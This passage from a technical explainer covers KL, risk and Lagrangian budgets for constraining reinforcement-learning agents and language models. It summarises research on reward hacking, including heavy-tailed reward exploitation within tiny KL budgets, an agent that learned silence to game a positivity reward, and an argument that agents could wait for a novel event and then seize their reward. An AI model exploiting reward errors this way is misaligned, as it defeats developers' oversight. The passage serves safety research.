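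Another post, *when to use quantilization*, examines when the guarantee is worth having. The guarantee depends on the assumption that effects missing from the reward can only be bad. If the reference policy's ordinary actions also have large benefits missing from the reward, a quantilizer may lose them, and only exact imitation keeps the loss bounded. If the missing harms can't exceed a modest size, taking the best action may offer a better guarantee.

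### When errors in the reward have heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, some policies have arbitrarily high expected reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from that policy.

Suppose the reward model overrates a few answers, and the reference policy produces an answer overrated by more than s with probability 1/s³. An agent that gives such answers with probability 10/s gains at least about 10 in expected reward. With s = 1,000, it gives them one time in 100, and its divergence is 0.15 nats. With s = 1,000,000, it gives them one time in 100,000 and still gains at least about 10, but its divergence is only 0.0003 nats. The divergence falls because the extra reward per answer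 grows faster than the logarithm of the factor by which the agent raises the probability of such answers.

All of this gain is error. If true usefulness has a light tail, the agent uses its budget but stays about as useful as the reference policy. This outcome need not be dangerous, although Kwa and colleagues call it catastrophic. But the theorem holds for any heavy-tailed quantity, so if the harm from the reference policy's rarest actions has a heavy tail, some policies within a tiny KL budget cause enormous expected harm.

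Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found light ones. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models greatly overrated. An agent that used the best of these 1 percent of the time would diverge by more than 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in reward. They prove that loosening the KL penalty raises true usefulness without limit if errors have light tails and are independent of true usefulness. Real reward models get worse under heavy optimization, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent.

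Developers can prevent the heavy-tailed case by bounding the reward, but a trading agent with clipped rewards could be penalized equally for a large loss and a ruinous one. A ratio cap limits the expected error to t times the reference policy's average error, but it doesn't make the agent useful. Kwa and colleagues also study agents that pick at random among answers above a reward threshold, as a quantilizer does. With heavy-tailed errors, true usefulness falls back to the reference policy's average as the threshold rises.

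### When the reference policy is uncertain

The reference policy is usually a model that imitates people the developers trust. Cohen and colleagues argue that this makes a KL budget much weaker than it looks. Suppose a trusted employee never deletes backups, but an imitator with limited data gives deletion a probability of one in 1,000. An agent that deletes backups at that rate has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the employee.

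Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the employee's behavior and gives shorter ones more weight. Each explanation has a twin that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts that the employee will maximize the agent's reward. Past data can't rule out the twin, because the event has never happened. If describing the switch takes Δ extra bits, the twin has at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight. An agent can therefore wait for the event and then maximize reward with a total divergence of about Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, however long it continues.

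More training data barely helps, because the budget that would prevent such a switch grows with the data more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

No real model is an ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text. An agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's and served as the reference policy. The agent's reward was how positive the student sounded. With a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies, and staying silent after that added almost none. When another model compared the transcripts, it preferred plain Mixtral to this agent 89 percent of the time. With a budget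 of 10 nats, the agent stayed silent less often, but the other model still preferred plain Mixtral 85 percent of the time.

For a budget of 10 nats to permit this behavior every time, at most about one conversation in 22,000 (e¹⁰) would need to look like this. Cohen and colleagues doubt that silent teachers are that common in real conversations, so the agent had probably moved further from human behavior than from the model of it. The result shows that a hard limit on divergence can permit a large change in behavior. The behavior was condescending at worst, though, and it doesn't confirm the part of the theory about agents that seize control of their reward.

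The experiment also shows why designers should budget the total divergence rather than the average per token. Longer conversations with the same total budget had a lower average per token, but the agent was silent at least as often. A limit of 0.15 nats per token, the target in *Pixelis*, would allow 38 nats over one of the shorter, 256-token conversations.

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible explanation of the trusted person's behavior assigns to it, and the agent asks a person for help when these probabilities add up to less than 1. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the trusted person does, so an agent within K nats of the imitator is also within K nats of the trusted person. Nobody yet knows how to compute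 such an imitator efficiently. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible.

### Other ways to limit divergence

Some alternatives to KL, such as total variation distance, are worse. Total variation measures how much probability has moved but not where. Even if the reference policy is perfect, a limit on total variation lets the agent shift a little probability onto an action that policy would never take. A KL budget forbids this, because the divergence would be infinite.

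The chi-squared divergence, Σ π(a)²/π₀(a) − 1, is stricter than KL because it grows with the ratio π(a)/π₀(a) instead of the ratio's logarithm. If an agent takes an action 1 percent of the time and the reference policy takes it with probability 10⁻²⁰, this adds about 0.4 nats to the KL divergence but 10¹⁶ to the chi-squared divergence. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) recommends the chi-squared divergence because it shows how well a reward model that is accurate on the reference policy's answers will remain accurate on the agent's.

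Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, replace the distance limit with a restriction to answers that the reward model can judge. They call a token unsupported if it doesn't occur in that context according to a model of the reward model's training data. The reward model picked the better of two answers 76 percent of the time when all the tokens were supported, but only 58 percent of the time when some weren't.

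Dai and colleagues' method gives unsupported tokens the lowest possible value and leaves the others alone. Quality, as judged by a larger model, kept rising at divergences where it had already fallen under a KL penalty. This is good evidence that distance from the trusted policy is a crude measure of how unreliable the reward model is. But language models give nearly every token some probability, so designers have to choose a cutoff for what counts as unsupported, and an uncertain model of the data may put that boundary in the wrong place. Dai and colleagues also assume that the reward model is reliable inside the boundary.

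Correcting the reward model may make a KL limit unnecessary. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), once the reward model had learned not to overrate unfamiliar answers, a policy trained without a KL penalty moved far from the reference policy and did better than one trained with the penalty. With an ordinary reward model, removing the penalty made the policy much worse. *GARDO* (2025) argues that reward hacking in image generators occurs only where the proxy reward ranks two samples in the wrong order. A KL limit restrains the agent whether the ranking is right or wrong.

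### Choosing the number

Designers can find the largest useful budget by experiment. They train at several budgets, or save copies of the model during one run, and have people judge the answers by a standard that played no part in training. Then they plot the judged quality against the divergence and set the budget at the point where quality starts to fall.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, mapped such curves with a large reward model in place of human judges and smaller ones as the proxies. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. The gain in true quality closely followed

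R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants fitted to the data, and β is no longer the KL coefficient. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, that is a divergence of 4 nats. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the second formula also fits methods that learn from human comparisons without a separate reward model.

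In Gao and colleagues' experiments, true quality depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting policy, so a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. True quality peaked at almost the same divergence for a policy model five times larger. That divergence doesn't carry over between training methods, though, because reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. A budget tuned for one method may be much too loose or too tight for another.

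The peak also depends on how much data the reward model was trained on. Aouad and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, the gain in true quality grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of human comparisons and K is the KL budget. The budget should therefore grow like log M. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises log M only from 6.4 to 12.6, so 500 times as much data justifies about twice the budget. In their experiments, the square root of log M fitted the height of the quality peak well, though log M fitted about equally well for the smallest reward model. These tests support the predicted gain more directly than the rule for setting the budget.

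Some developers use a rule of thumb instead. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) discarded every run that ended above 20 nats, because in its authors' experience such runs tended to produce repetitive text that exploited the reward. This rule would not have excluded the silent teacher, which had a budget of exactly 20 nats.

A tight budget around a weak reference policy also limits performance. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that an agent can come close to the best possible performance under a divergence penalty only if the reference policy or the proxy reward is already good enough.

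The peak is only an upper limit for the budget because, as with impact, average quality can still be rising when a catastrophe becomes possible. Staying well below the peak often gives up little average quality. Under the best-of-n formula, a quarter of the peak's divergence gives three quarters of the maximum gain, whatever the values of α and β.

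## Setting a budget for risk

A risk budget limits harm directly, whereas impact and divergence budgets prevent it indirectly, by keeping the agent's effects small or its behavior familiar. Harm depends partly on chance, so designers have to choose whether to limit its average, its probability or its worst cases.

Suppose an episode is one night of work on the customer records, and its cost C is the number of records the agent loses. A careless policy loses one record on one night in ten. A gambling policy loses 100 records on one night in 1,000, or about once every three years. Both lose 0.1 records per night on average.

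### Four kinds of limit

A standard constrained Markov decision process limits the expected total cost:

E[C] ≤ b

With b = 0.1, both policies are feasible, and so is one that loses a million records on one night in ten million. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* notes that the best policy under such a limit can mix rare catastrophes with frequent, overly cautious behavior. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) saw a similar split when they trained agents to balance a simulated double pendulum. Under an average limit, the agents put the task first from some starting positions and safety first from others. They met the limit on average, but their costs varied widely between episodes.

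A chance constraint limits the probability that the cost exceeds a threshold:

P(C > b) ≤ δ

The choice of b and δ can reverse which policy is allowed. With b = 0 and δ = 1 percent, the careless policy is ruled out and the gambling policy is feasible. With b = 10 and δ = 0.05 percent, the careless policy is feasible and the gambling policy is ruled out. A chance constraint also ignores how far the cost exceeds b, so losing 100 records counts the same as losing all of them.

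Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst episodes. If those episodes make up a share 1 − α of the total, the limit is

CVaR_α(C) = min_ν [ν + E[(C − ν)⁺]/(1 − α)] ≤ b

where (C − ν)⁺ is the amount by which C exceeds ν, or zero if it doesn't. The best ν is the cost at the edge of the worst share, and the second term adds the average excess beyond it. For the worst 1 percent of nights, the careless policy has a CVaR of 1, because it loses a record on every one of them. The gambling policy has a CVaR of 10, because it loses 100 records on a tenth of those nights and none on the rest.

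The strictest form requires C ≤ b in every episode. Researchers often write that such a limit holds "almost surely", meaning with probability one.

| Measure | Careless policy | Gambling policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability of losing any record | 10% | 0.1% |
| Probability of losing more than 10 records | 0 | 0.1% |
| Average of the worst 10% of nights | 1 | 1 |
| Average of the worst 1% of nights | 1 | 10 |
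| Average of the worst 0.1% of nights | 1 | 100 |
| Highest cost on any night | 1 | 100 |

CVaR equals the expected cost when the share covers all episodes, and it approaches the highest cost as the share shrinks. If the share is much larger than the probability of a catastrophe, harmless episodes lower the average. At a share of 10 percent, CVaR is the same for both policies.

Some methods instead limit the expected excess of C over a threshold b, E[(C − b)⁺] ≤ β. This constraint is simpler to train with, and it also limits CVaR, because the average of C over the worst 1 percent of episodes is then at most b + 100β.

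### Carrying the remaining budget

To stay within a limit in every episode, an agent needs to know how much of its budget is left. Let cₜ be the cost at step t and zₜ the remaining budget, so that

z₀ = b and zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − cₜ.

Designers add z to the information the agent uses to choose its actions. Suppose the agent must process three batches in a night and may lose at most three records in total. A careful method adds 1 to usefulness and never loses a record. A fast method adds 3 but has a 10 percent chance of losing two records.

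The agent starts with z = 3 and uses the fast method on the first batch, because even a loss would leave z at 1. If it loses nothing, z stays at 3 and the agent uses the fast method again. If it loses two records, another loss would take z to −1, so it uses the careful method for the rest of the night. Its expected usefulness is 8.42, compared with 9 for an agent with no limit.

An agent that doesn't know z has to assume the worst. Two losses would exceed the limit, so it can use the fast method on only one batch, which gives it a usefulness of 5. Both agents obey the same limit, so most of the second agent's caution comes from missing information.

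Sootla and colleagues found this kind of hedging when they removed z from their double-pendulum agent. Its costs fell far below the budget, and its performance dropped significantly. On a simpler pendulum task, where every episode started in nearly the same position, removing z did little harm because the remaining budget changed in much the same way each time.

To enforce the limit, they replace the agent's reward with a penalty at every step where z is negative. Costs are never negative, so an agent that has gone over budget stays over. They prove that if the penalty is infinite and the best policy still has a finite score, that policy stays within the limit with probability one. In practice the penalty has to be finite. They tried penalties from 0, where the agent stops earning reward, to 100,000. With a budget of 40, they tested 100 episodes from each of five training runs. The average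 cost stayed between 37.6 and 38.4 across these penalties, and at least 95 percent of episodes were within budget. Average performance varied more, from 72 to 84, and was best with a penalty of 1,000. The designer still has to choose a penalty, but its size had little effect on the level of caution.

*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) uses the remaining budget, z, to decide which situations are still feasible. A situation that is acceptable with a large budget left may be unacceptable with a small one, so the method defines a separate set of feasible situations for each value of z.

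### What penalties on overruns achieve

Once the agent knows z, designers can penalize overruns instead of the cost itself. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, show that the form of the penalty determines which kind of limit results. An infinite penalty for any overrun gives a limit that holds in every episode. A fixed penalty L for each episode that goes over budget makes the agent maximize

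U − L · P(C > b)

and a penalty of λ for each unit of the overrun makes it maximize

U − λE[(C − b)⁺].

The agent's best policy under the fixed penalty is also the best under a chance constraint with δ equal to that policy's own probability of going over budget. Similarly, the best policy under the proportional penalty is also the best under some limit on the expected excess. The reasoning is the same as in TurnTrout's proof about exchange rates and search radii. The converse also fails here, because there may be no penalty that produces a given δ.

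In the example with three batches, if L is below 20, the agent always uses the fast method and exceeds its limit on 2.8 percent of nights. If L is between 20 and 22, it takes a second risk only when it has lost records on the first batch, and exceeds the limit on 1 percent of nights. Above 22, it never exceeds the limit. A designer who would accept 2 percent therefore gets 2.8 percent, 1 percent or zero, unless L is exactly 20 and the agent happens to randomize in the right proportion.

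Designers can at least guarantee an upper bound:

P(C > b) ≤ (U_free − U_safe)/L

where U_free is the best usefulness without a limit and U_safe the best under a limit that holds in every episode. In the example, the difference is 9 − 8.42 = 0.58, so a penalty of 58 guarantees a probability of at most 1 percent, though a little over 20 would have been enough. Designers rarely know these two values in advance. Jiang and colleagues start with a large penalty and cut it by 5 percent whenever all recent episodes were within the limit, until it reaches a minimum that may need tuning for each environment.

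The two penalties also have different effects after an overrun. Under a fixed penalty, an agent that has already lost four records gets no further penalty for losing more, so it goes back to the fast method. A proportional penalty increases with every further record lost, so it is safer if the damage can keep growing.

For agents that work continuously rather than in separate episodes, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, keep a running total of how far the agent is over or under its limit. The penalty per unit rises gradually with the accumulated overrun and then levels off, so no single step can incur an enormous penalty. They prove that, with high probability, the total violation after T steps grows roughly as √T, so the average violation per step falls about tenfold when T grows a hundredfold. But the limit applies only to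 the long-run average, so a long period under the limit can offset a severe violation.

### A test of average and tail limits

*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* compares the two kinds of limit in CarGoal1, a simulated task in which a car must reach goals without entering hazardous areas. With a budget of 25, some agents had a limit on average cost, and others had a limit of nearly zero on the expected excess over 25. For each kind of limit, the researchers trained some agents for this budget alone and others to accept any budget from 0 to 30. The table gives averages from five training runs, with 1,000 test episodes each.

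| Limit | Budgets in training | Return | Average cost | Episodes over budget | Average cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 0 to 30 | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Expected excess | 0 to 30 | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| Average cost | 25 only | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| Expected excess | 25 only | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |

Among flexible agents, which accept any budget, the tail limit reduced overruns by about three quarters and lowered the return by only 2 percent. This comparison understates the loss in return, because the best agents with an average limit had a return of 36.8, about 10 percent more than the flexible agents with a tail limit. Agents trained only for a budget of 25 almost never exceeded it under the tail limit, but their return was 18 percent lower.

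On average, they also used only 2.9 of their allowance of 25. Some unused allowance is unavoidable, because an agent that aimed for exactly 25 would often overshoot, but such a large unused share suggests that the agents were more cautious than the limit required.

Caution about bad outcomes doesn't have to reduce the average return. In *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2022) limited the average cost and gave extra weight during training to episodes in which the agent earned little reward. In simulated navigation tasks, these agents earned more than ordinary ones under the same cost limit. The researchers attribute this to better exploration and continued work on the agents' weaknesses. The extra weight does not itself limit the highest costs.

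Language models can also use a remaining budget. In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) give each response a harm budget of 10 and update the remainder as the model writes. Their method generates several possible continuations, predicts which will stay within budget and keeps the most helpful of those. Responses stayed within budget 91 percent of the time with Alpaca-7B, which has no safety training, and 100 percent of the time with the safety-trained Beaver-7B. The Alpaca-7B result shows how far an approximate search can fall short of the theoretical guarantee, which is a probability approaching one.

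Competing methods with a weighted penalty on harm kept average harm at a reasonable level but exceeded the limit on individual responses, and they were too cautious with answers that were already safe. One of them mostly gave very short answers to avoid exceeding the limit. Ji and colleagues also found that knowing the remaining budget didn't help methods that choose one token at a time. The budget doesn't affect such a method's choices until it runs out, and by then the response can't recover, so an agent has to look ahead to ration its budget.

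### Changing the budget during training

The budget used during training can differ from the final one. In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) start with a strict budget and loosen it, because they noticed that agents with smaller budgets caused smaller bursts of harm early in training. In one set of tasks, they raised the budget from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. They also tried two automatic schedules, which raise the budget when recent costs are comfortably low and reduce it when they are too high.

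On a pendulum task, both automatic schedules considerably reduced the number of training episodes that broke the limit, but there was still a burst of violations at the start. Training also takes longer because the agent effectively learns a series of policies. The method assumes the agent can do its task under every budget in the schedule. If the first budget is too tight, the agent may learn only to stay still.

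*Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization* (Ma, Ji and Gao, 2024) instead starts with a loose budget so that the agent can explore. The algorithm alternates between maximizing reward within the current budget and minimizing cost without losing the reward it has reached. The lower cost then becomes the next budget. If training settles at a cost above or below the intended budget, a further step moves the cost back toward it.

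In a test on a simulated four-legged robot with eight costs, each with a budget of 2, all the methods met the limits. The alternating method earned a reward of 0.93. A preset schedule that gradually tightened the budget earned 0.86, barely more than the 0.85 earned with a fixed budget. In one navigation task, however, the alternating method used only about 1 of its budget of 25 and earned less reward than most of the other methods.

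The choice between the two directions depends mainly on where training happens. Ma and colleagues accept violations during training and require only that the finished policy meets the limit, which is reasonable in a simulator. If mistakes during training do real damage, starting with a strict budget is better.

### Choosing the budget at deployment

Because the budget is the starting value of z, a single policy can work with many budgets. *Sauté RL* reports experiments with agents trained on a budget of 60 and tested on budgets of 40 and 80. These agents performed about as well as agents trained for those budgets, but went over budget in a few episodes. Agents trained with a random budget between 5 and 100 in each episode stayed within the new budgets more reliably.

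The company can lower the budget before a busy season or raise it for a test database without retraining the agent. Whoever runs the agent can also raise the budget in seconds, so the company has to control who can change it.

An agent can also track how much of its budget remains for each kind of cost separately. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* tests this on a harder navigation task with separate costs for entering hazardous areas, touching vases and moving them. The budget for touching vases was zero in all four cases below.

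| Hazard budget | Vase-movement budget | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 13.3 |
| 0 | 25 | 6.6 |
| 25 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.3 |

Tightening the hazard budget alone lowers the return by 6.7, and tightening the vase-movement budget alone lowers it by 10.9. Tightening both lowers it by 13.6, less than the sum of 17.6, so their effects partly overlap. But this is weak evidence that budgets avoid stacking, because the return is already near zero with both at their tightest and may have had little further to fall. The agents also didn't fully meet the tightest budgets, and still had an average hazard cost of 2.7 with all three budgets set to zero.

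### Matching the limit to the harm

A limit on expected cost suits a frequent minor harm. The careless policy loses about 36 records a year, and the company probably cares about that total. Forbidding any loss on any night would be much stricter. If every useful method might lose a record, the agent could comply only by doing nothing. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that a limit on every episode can be too restrictive for some applications.

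For a rare catastrophe, a limit on every episode is best if some useful policy can always meet it, for example by always keeping a backup. If a hardware failure could destroy the records whatever the agent does, no policy can meet such a limit, and the company needs a chance constraint instead. The probability in that constraint should cover the whole period of use, because a chance of one in 1,000 per night becomes 31 percent over a year. If several mechanisms guard against different disasters, the total has to be divided among them. When the size of the disaster matters as well as its probability, CVaR is more suitable, provided the share of worst episodes it averages over is about as small as the probability of the disaster.

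All of these limits require the agent to have an estimate of the catastrophe's cost. In 1,000 nights of trial and error, the gambling policy has a 37 percent chance of never losing a record, in which case its measured cost is zero under every form of limit. Designers can use pessimistic cost estimates, or limit something that happens often enough to measure, such as working without a backup.

The company can also combine limits. An average limit of 0.1 records per night with a cap of 10 on any one night allows the careless policy and rules out the gambling one.

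## Enforcing several budgets with Lagrange multipliers

Once designers have set budgets for impact, divergence and risk, they still have to train an agent that stays within them. The most common method is dual ascent, which gives each budget its own multiplier and repeats two steps. First, the training algorithm improves the policy a little on the objective

U − Σ λₖcₖ

which is the summed-penalty objective with the current multipliers as weights. Then it updates every multiplier:

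λₖ ← max(0, λₖ + η(cₖ − bₖ))

where η is a step size. A multiplier rises while its cost exceeds the budget and falls while there is room to spare. It stops at zero, because a negative multiplier would reward the agent for raising the cost. With η = 0 the multipliers never move, so fixed penalties are a special case of this method.

### A run by hand

In the earlier one-variable example, usefulness is 10x − x²/2 and the budget on x is 6. Suppose for simplicity that the agent finds its best policy, x = 10 − λ, after every update. The multiplier starts at zero and the step size is 0.5.

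| Update | λ | x | Amount over budget | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 | +2 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 2 | +1 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 1 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 0.5 | +0.25 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 6.25 | 0.25 | +0.125 |

Each update halves the distance between λ and 4, so x approaches 6. The designer supplied only the budget of 6 and the step size. If the usefulness of x rises to 20x − x²/2, the same procedure takes λ to 14 and x still approaches 6.

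With budgets of 6, 7 and 8, the first update raises the three multipliers to 2, 1.5 and 1. Their total of 4.5 is more than necessary and pushes x down to 5.5, below all three budgets, so the penalties briefly stack. But the multiplier on the loosest budget returns to zero after the second update, and the one on the middle budget after the seventh. The remaining multiplier then approaches 4.

Overlapping budgets can still make training less stable. With three budgets of 6, all three multipliers move together, so the total weight changes three times as fast as with one. At a step size of 0.7, training settles with a single budget, but with three copies the total weight jumps between 0 and 8.4 forever, and x between 10 and 1.6. Designers who add a near-duplicate budget may therefore have to reduce the step size.

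### Choosing a step size instead of a weight

Dual ascent replaces several penalty weights with a step size, which someone also has to choose. Ramirez and colleagues argue that the step size is easier to choose because it affects only how well the algorithm solves the problem, while a penalty weight changes the problem itself.

Their experiments support this. In the example where half of a network's parameters had to be zero, the penalty method took seven runs, two to bracket the target and five to narrow the gap. A method that adjusts the multiplier can need only one. For the classifier with the 70 percent target, they reused the 20 penalty weights as step sizes for the multiplier. None had worked as a weight, but 15 worked as step sizes, bringing the average within a percentage point of the target. The five smallest failed because the multiplier rose too slowly to reach its final value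 before training ended.

Updating the multiplier slowed training by about 5 percent on the classifier and less than 2 percent on the sparse network. But both are supervised learning tasks with a single limit. An agent with several budgets has to estimate each cost from a limited number of episodes, and its multipliers all change at once.

If a multiplier never stops rising, there is often no policy that meets the corresponding budget, a problem that a fixed penalty weight would not reveal.

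### Damping the oscillations

Real training changes the policy only slightly at each step, so the cost responds late to changes in the multiplier. By the time the cost falls to the budget, the multiplier is already too high. The agent becomes too cautious, the multiplier falls too far, and the cost exceeds the budget again.

Suppose that x moves only a tenth of the way toward 10 − λ after each update. The multiplier then climbs to more than twice its correct value of 4. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) proposes a remedy from control engineering. The ordinary update adds up past overruns, which engineers call integral control. The paper adds a proportional term, which responds to the current overrun, and a derivative term, which opposes increases in cost but doesn't slow decreases. The derivative term can act before the agent exceeds its budget.

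The version with only the first two terms is PI control. In the notation of Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, the update is

λ ← max(0, λ + η(cₜ − b) + ω(cₜ − cₜ₋₁))

where cₜ is the current cost, cₜ₋₁ is the previous one and ω is a damping coefficient. If the cost is above budget but already falling, the last term is negative and slows the rise of the multiplier. The table compares the plain update with a damped one that has ω = 4. Both have a step size of 0.5.

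| Update | Plain λ | Plain x | Damped λ | Damped x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 7.1 | 8.3 | 4.0 | 8.9 |
| 8 | 9.7 | 5.7 | 4.3 | 7.8 |
| 14 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| 22 | 1.3 | 6.1 | 4.1 | 6.3 |

Under the plain update, x drops well below the budget and is over it again by update 22. Damping removes the swing, but x takes longer to come down.

The augmented Lagrangian method is an older way to get the same effect. It keeps the multiplier and adds a penalty on the squared overrun, so that the weight in the policy step is

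max(0, λ + ω(c − b)).

Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that the two methods produce the same sequence of policies when a cost has to equal a target exactly, given matching coefficients and starting points. For upper limits, the sequences can differ, but both methods settle at the same solutions. Under standard regularity conditions, a large enough ω makes every strict local solution of the constrained problem reachable and removes the oscillation around it.

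This includes solutions that no fixed weight can produce. In the example with a budget on sin x, the plain method also fails because the agent jumps between the two extremes whenever λ crosses 1. With PI control and enough damping, Ramirez and colleagues found the correct x at every budget they tested.

The right ω depends on the solution, which nobody knows in advance. The oscillation persists if ω is too small, and training slows if ω is too large because the problem becomes ill-conditioned. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien suggest using schedules from the augmented Lagrangian method, such as raising ω whenever the overruns shrink too slowly.

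Their equivalence also requires exactly one policy step for each multiplier update. With more steps, PI control can do worse than no damping. If the agent in the one-variable example reaches its best policy between multiplier updates, a step size of 1.5 works without damping, but adding damping with ω = 1 makes x swing between 10 and 0 indefinitely. The explicit augmented Lagrangian method with the same two numbers settles quickly, and Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend it for such cases.

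*CSPO* corrects for the delay in another way, by adding an extra weight while the agent is over budget. This weight is proportional to the overrun divided by the squared steepness of the cost, so the correction is stronger when the cost responds less to changes in the policy. The extra weight disappears once the agent is within budget, so the solutions stay the same. Each budget gets its own correction. In simulated navigation and locomotion tasks, agents trained with CSPO got back within budget faster than those trained with earlier methods.

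### A bad starting point

Multipliers usually start at zero, so the agent begins training with no caution. This is acceptable in a simulator, but not where mistakes do real damage. Starting them high makes the agent too cautious instead. In the one-variable example, suppose λ starts at 20 and the step size is 0.01. The agent does nothing, which leaves it 6 units under budget, so λ falls by 0.06 per update. The agent stays idle for 167 updates before λ drops below 10. An agent that learns by trial and error may gain so little experience in that time that it remains idle afterwards.

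A multiplier can also become too high early in training. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) notes that the sum of past overruns grows rapidly when the limit is tight and the initial policy is unsafe. It replaces the sum with a weighted average in which old overruns fade. But once the overruns stop, this average falls to zero, and so does the multiplier computed from it. If the agent needs a positive multiplier to stay within budget, it will settle slightly over the limit, as it does under a squared penalty.

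Designers can avoid both extremes by estimating the multiplier before training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* does this for a language model with one cost budget and a fixed KL penalty. The method samples several answers to each prompt in a small calibration set, scores them for reward r and cost c, and gives each answer a weight of

exp((r − λc)/β)

where β is the KL coefficient. The weighted average cost approximates the cost of the policy that training with multiplier λ would ideally produce. This cost can only fall or stay level as λ rises, so a binary search finds the λ at which it equals the budget. If λ is somewhere between 0 and 16, ten halvings locate it to within 0.02, without any training runs.

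The method was designed to choose among a model's answers without retraining the model, but the same estimate could serve as a starting multiplier. The estimate may be wrong if the calibration prompts differ from those the model will receive, but dual ascent could then correct it, which would not happen with a fixed weight.

### When only the average stays within budget

With a step size of 2, the multiplier in the one-variable example alternates between 0 and 8, and x alternates between 10 and 2. The average of x is 6, but a company that stops training and ships the latest policy gets either an agent far over budget or one with a usefulness of 18 instead of 42.

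Many guarantees for dual ascent cover only this kind of average, but *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* points out that developers of language models deploy the policy from the end of training. The paper illustrates the problem with a game in which one player chooses x to maximize xy and the other chooses y to minimize it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both players take simultaneous gradient steps of size 0.1, each step moves them about 0.5 percent farther from the solution, and after 1,000 steps they are about 145 times as far away as when they started.

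The paper addresses this by predicting the next gradient and using the prediction to correct both the policy and the multipliers. If the agent can choose any probabilities for its answers, the final policy converges to the best one within the limits. For a neural network, the paper proves only that the policy gets close to the best one. How close depends on estimation errors and on which policies the network can represent. The KL penalty in the objective helps the proof because it leaves a single best policy for each set of multipliers.

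Without such a penalty, several policies can tie, as they do in the monitoring problem. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that stopping training at any point may then produce a policy that breaks the limits, even though the whole sequence of policies meets them on average. One way to use the whole sequence is to save every policy and pick among them at random. But saving thousands of copies of a large network takes too much storage, and averaging their parameters does not produce the average of the policies.

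### Updating the multipliers during deployment

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead run dual ascent only after training, while the agent is in use. During training, they give the policy the multipliers as an input and vary their values widely, so that it learns the best behavior for each. Once the agent is in use, the multipliers start at zero. After each short period, an algorithm compares the measured totals with the requirements and updates the multipliers, and the agent adjusts its behavior to the new values.

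A multiplier then equals the step size times the accumulated shortfall, as long as it stays above zero. When an agent has spent too little time at one site, the multiplier for that site rises until the agent goes there. The floor at zero limits how much the agent can offset later shortfalls by exceeding a requirement earlier.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the agent meets every requirement in the long run with probability one if some policy meets them all with room to spare and the measured totals are unbiased estimates. Under the same conditions, its average reward is at most ηB²/2 below the best possible, where B is the largest amount by which a single step can deviate from a requirement. With η = 0.01 and B = 1, the agent gives up at most 0.005 of reward per step on average.

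They tested this with a simulated agent that had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of its time in four regions. The agent met all four requirements in all 100 runs of 200,000 steps each. They also continued ordinary training during deployment on the simpler monitoring problem. There the policy switched sites about 8,000 updates after the multiplier had passed the switching point, because the agent had to relearn the behavior each time, and the shortfalls grew in the meantime.

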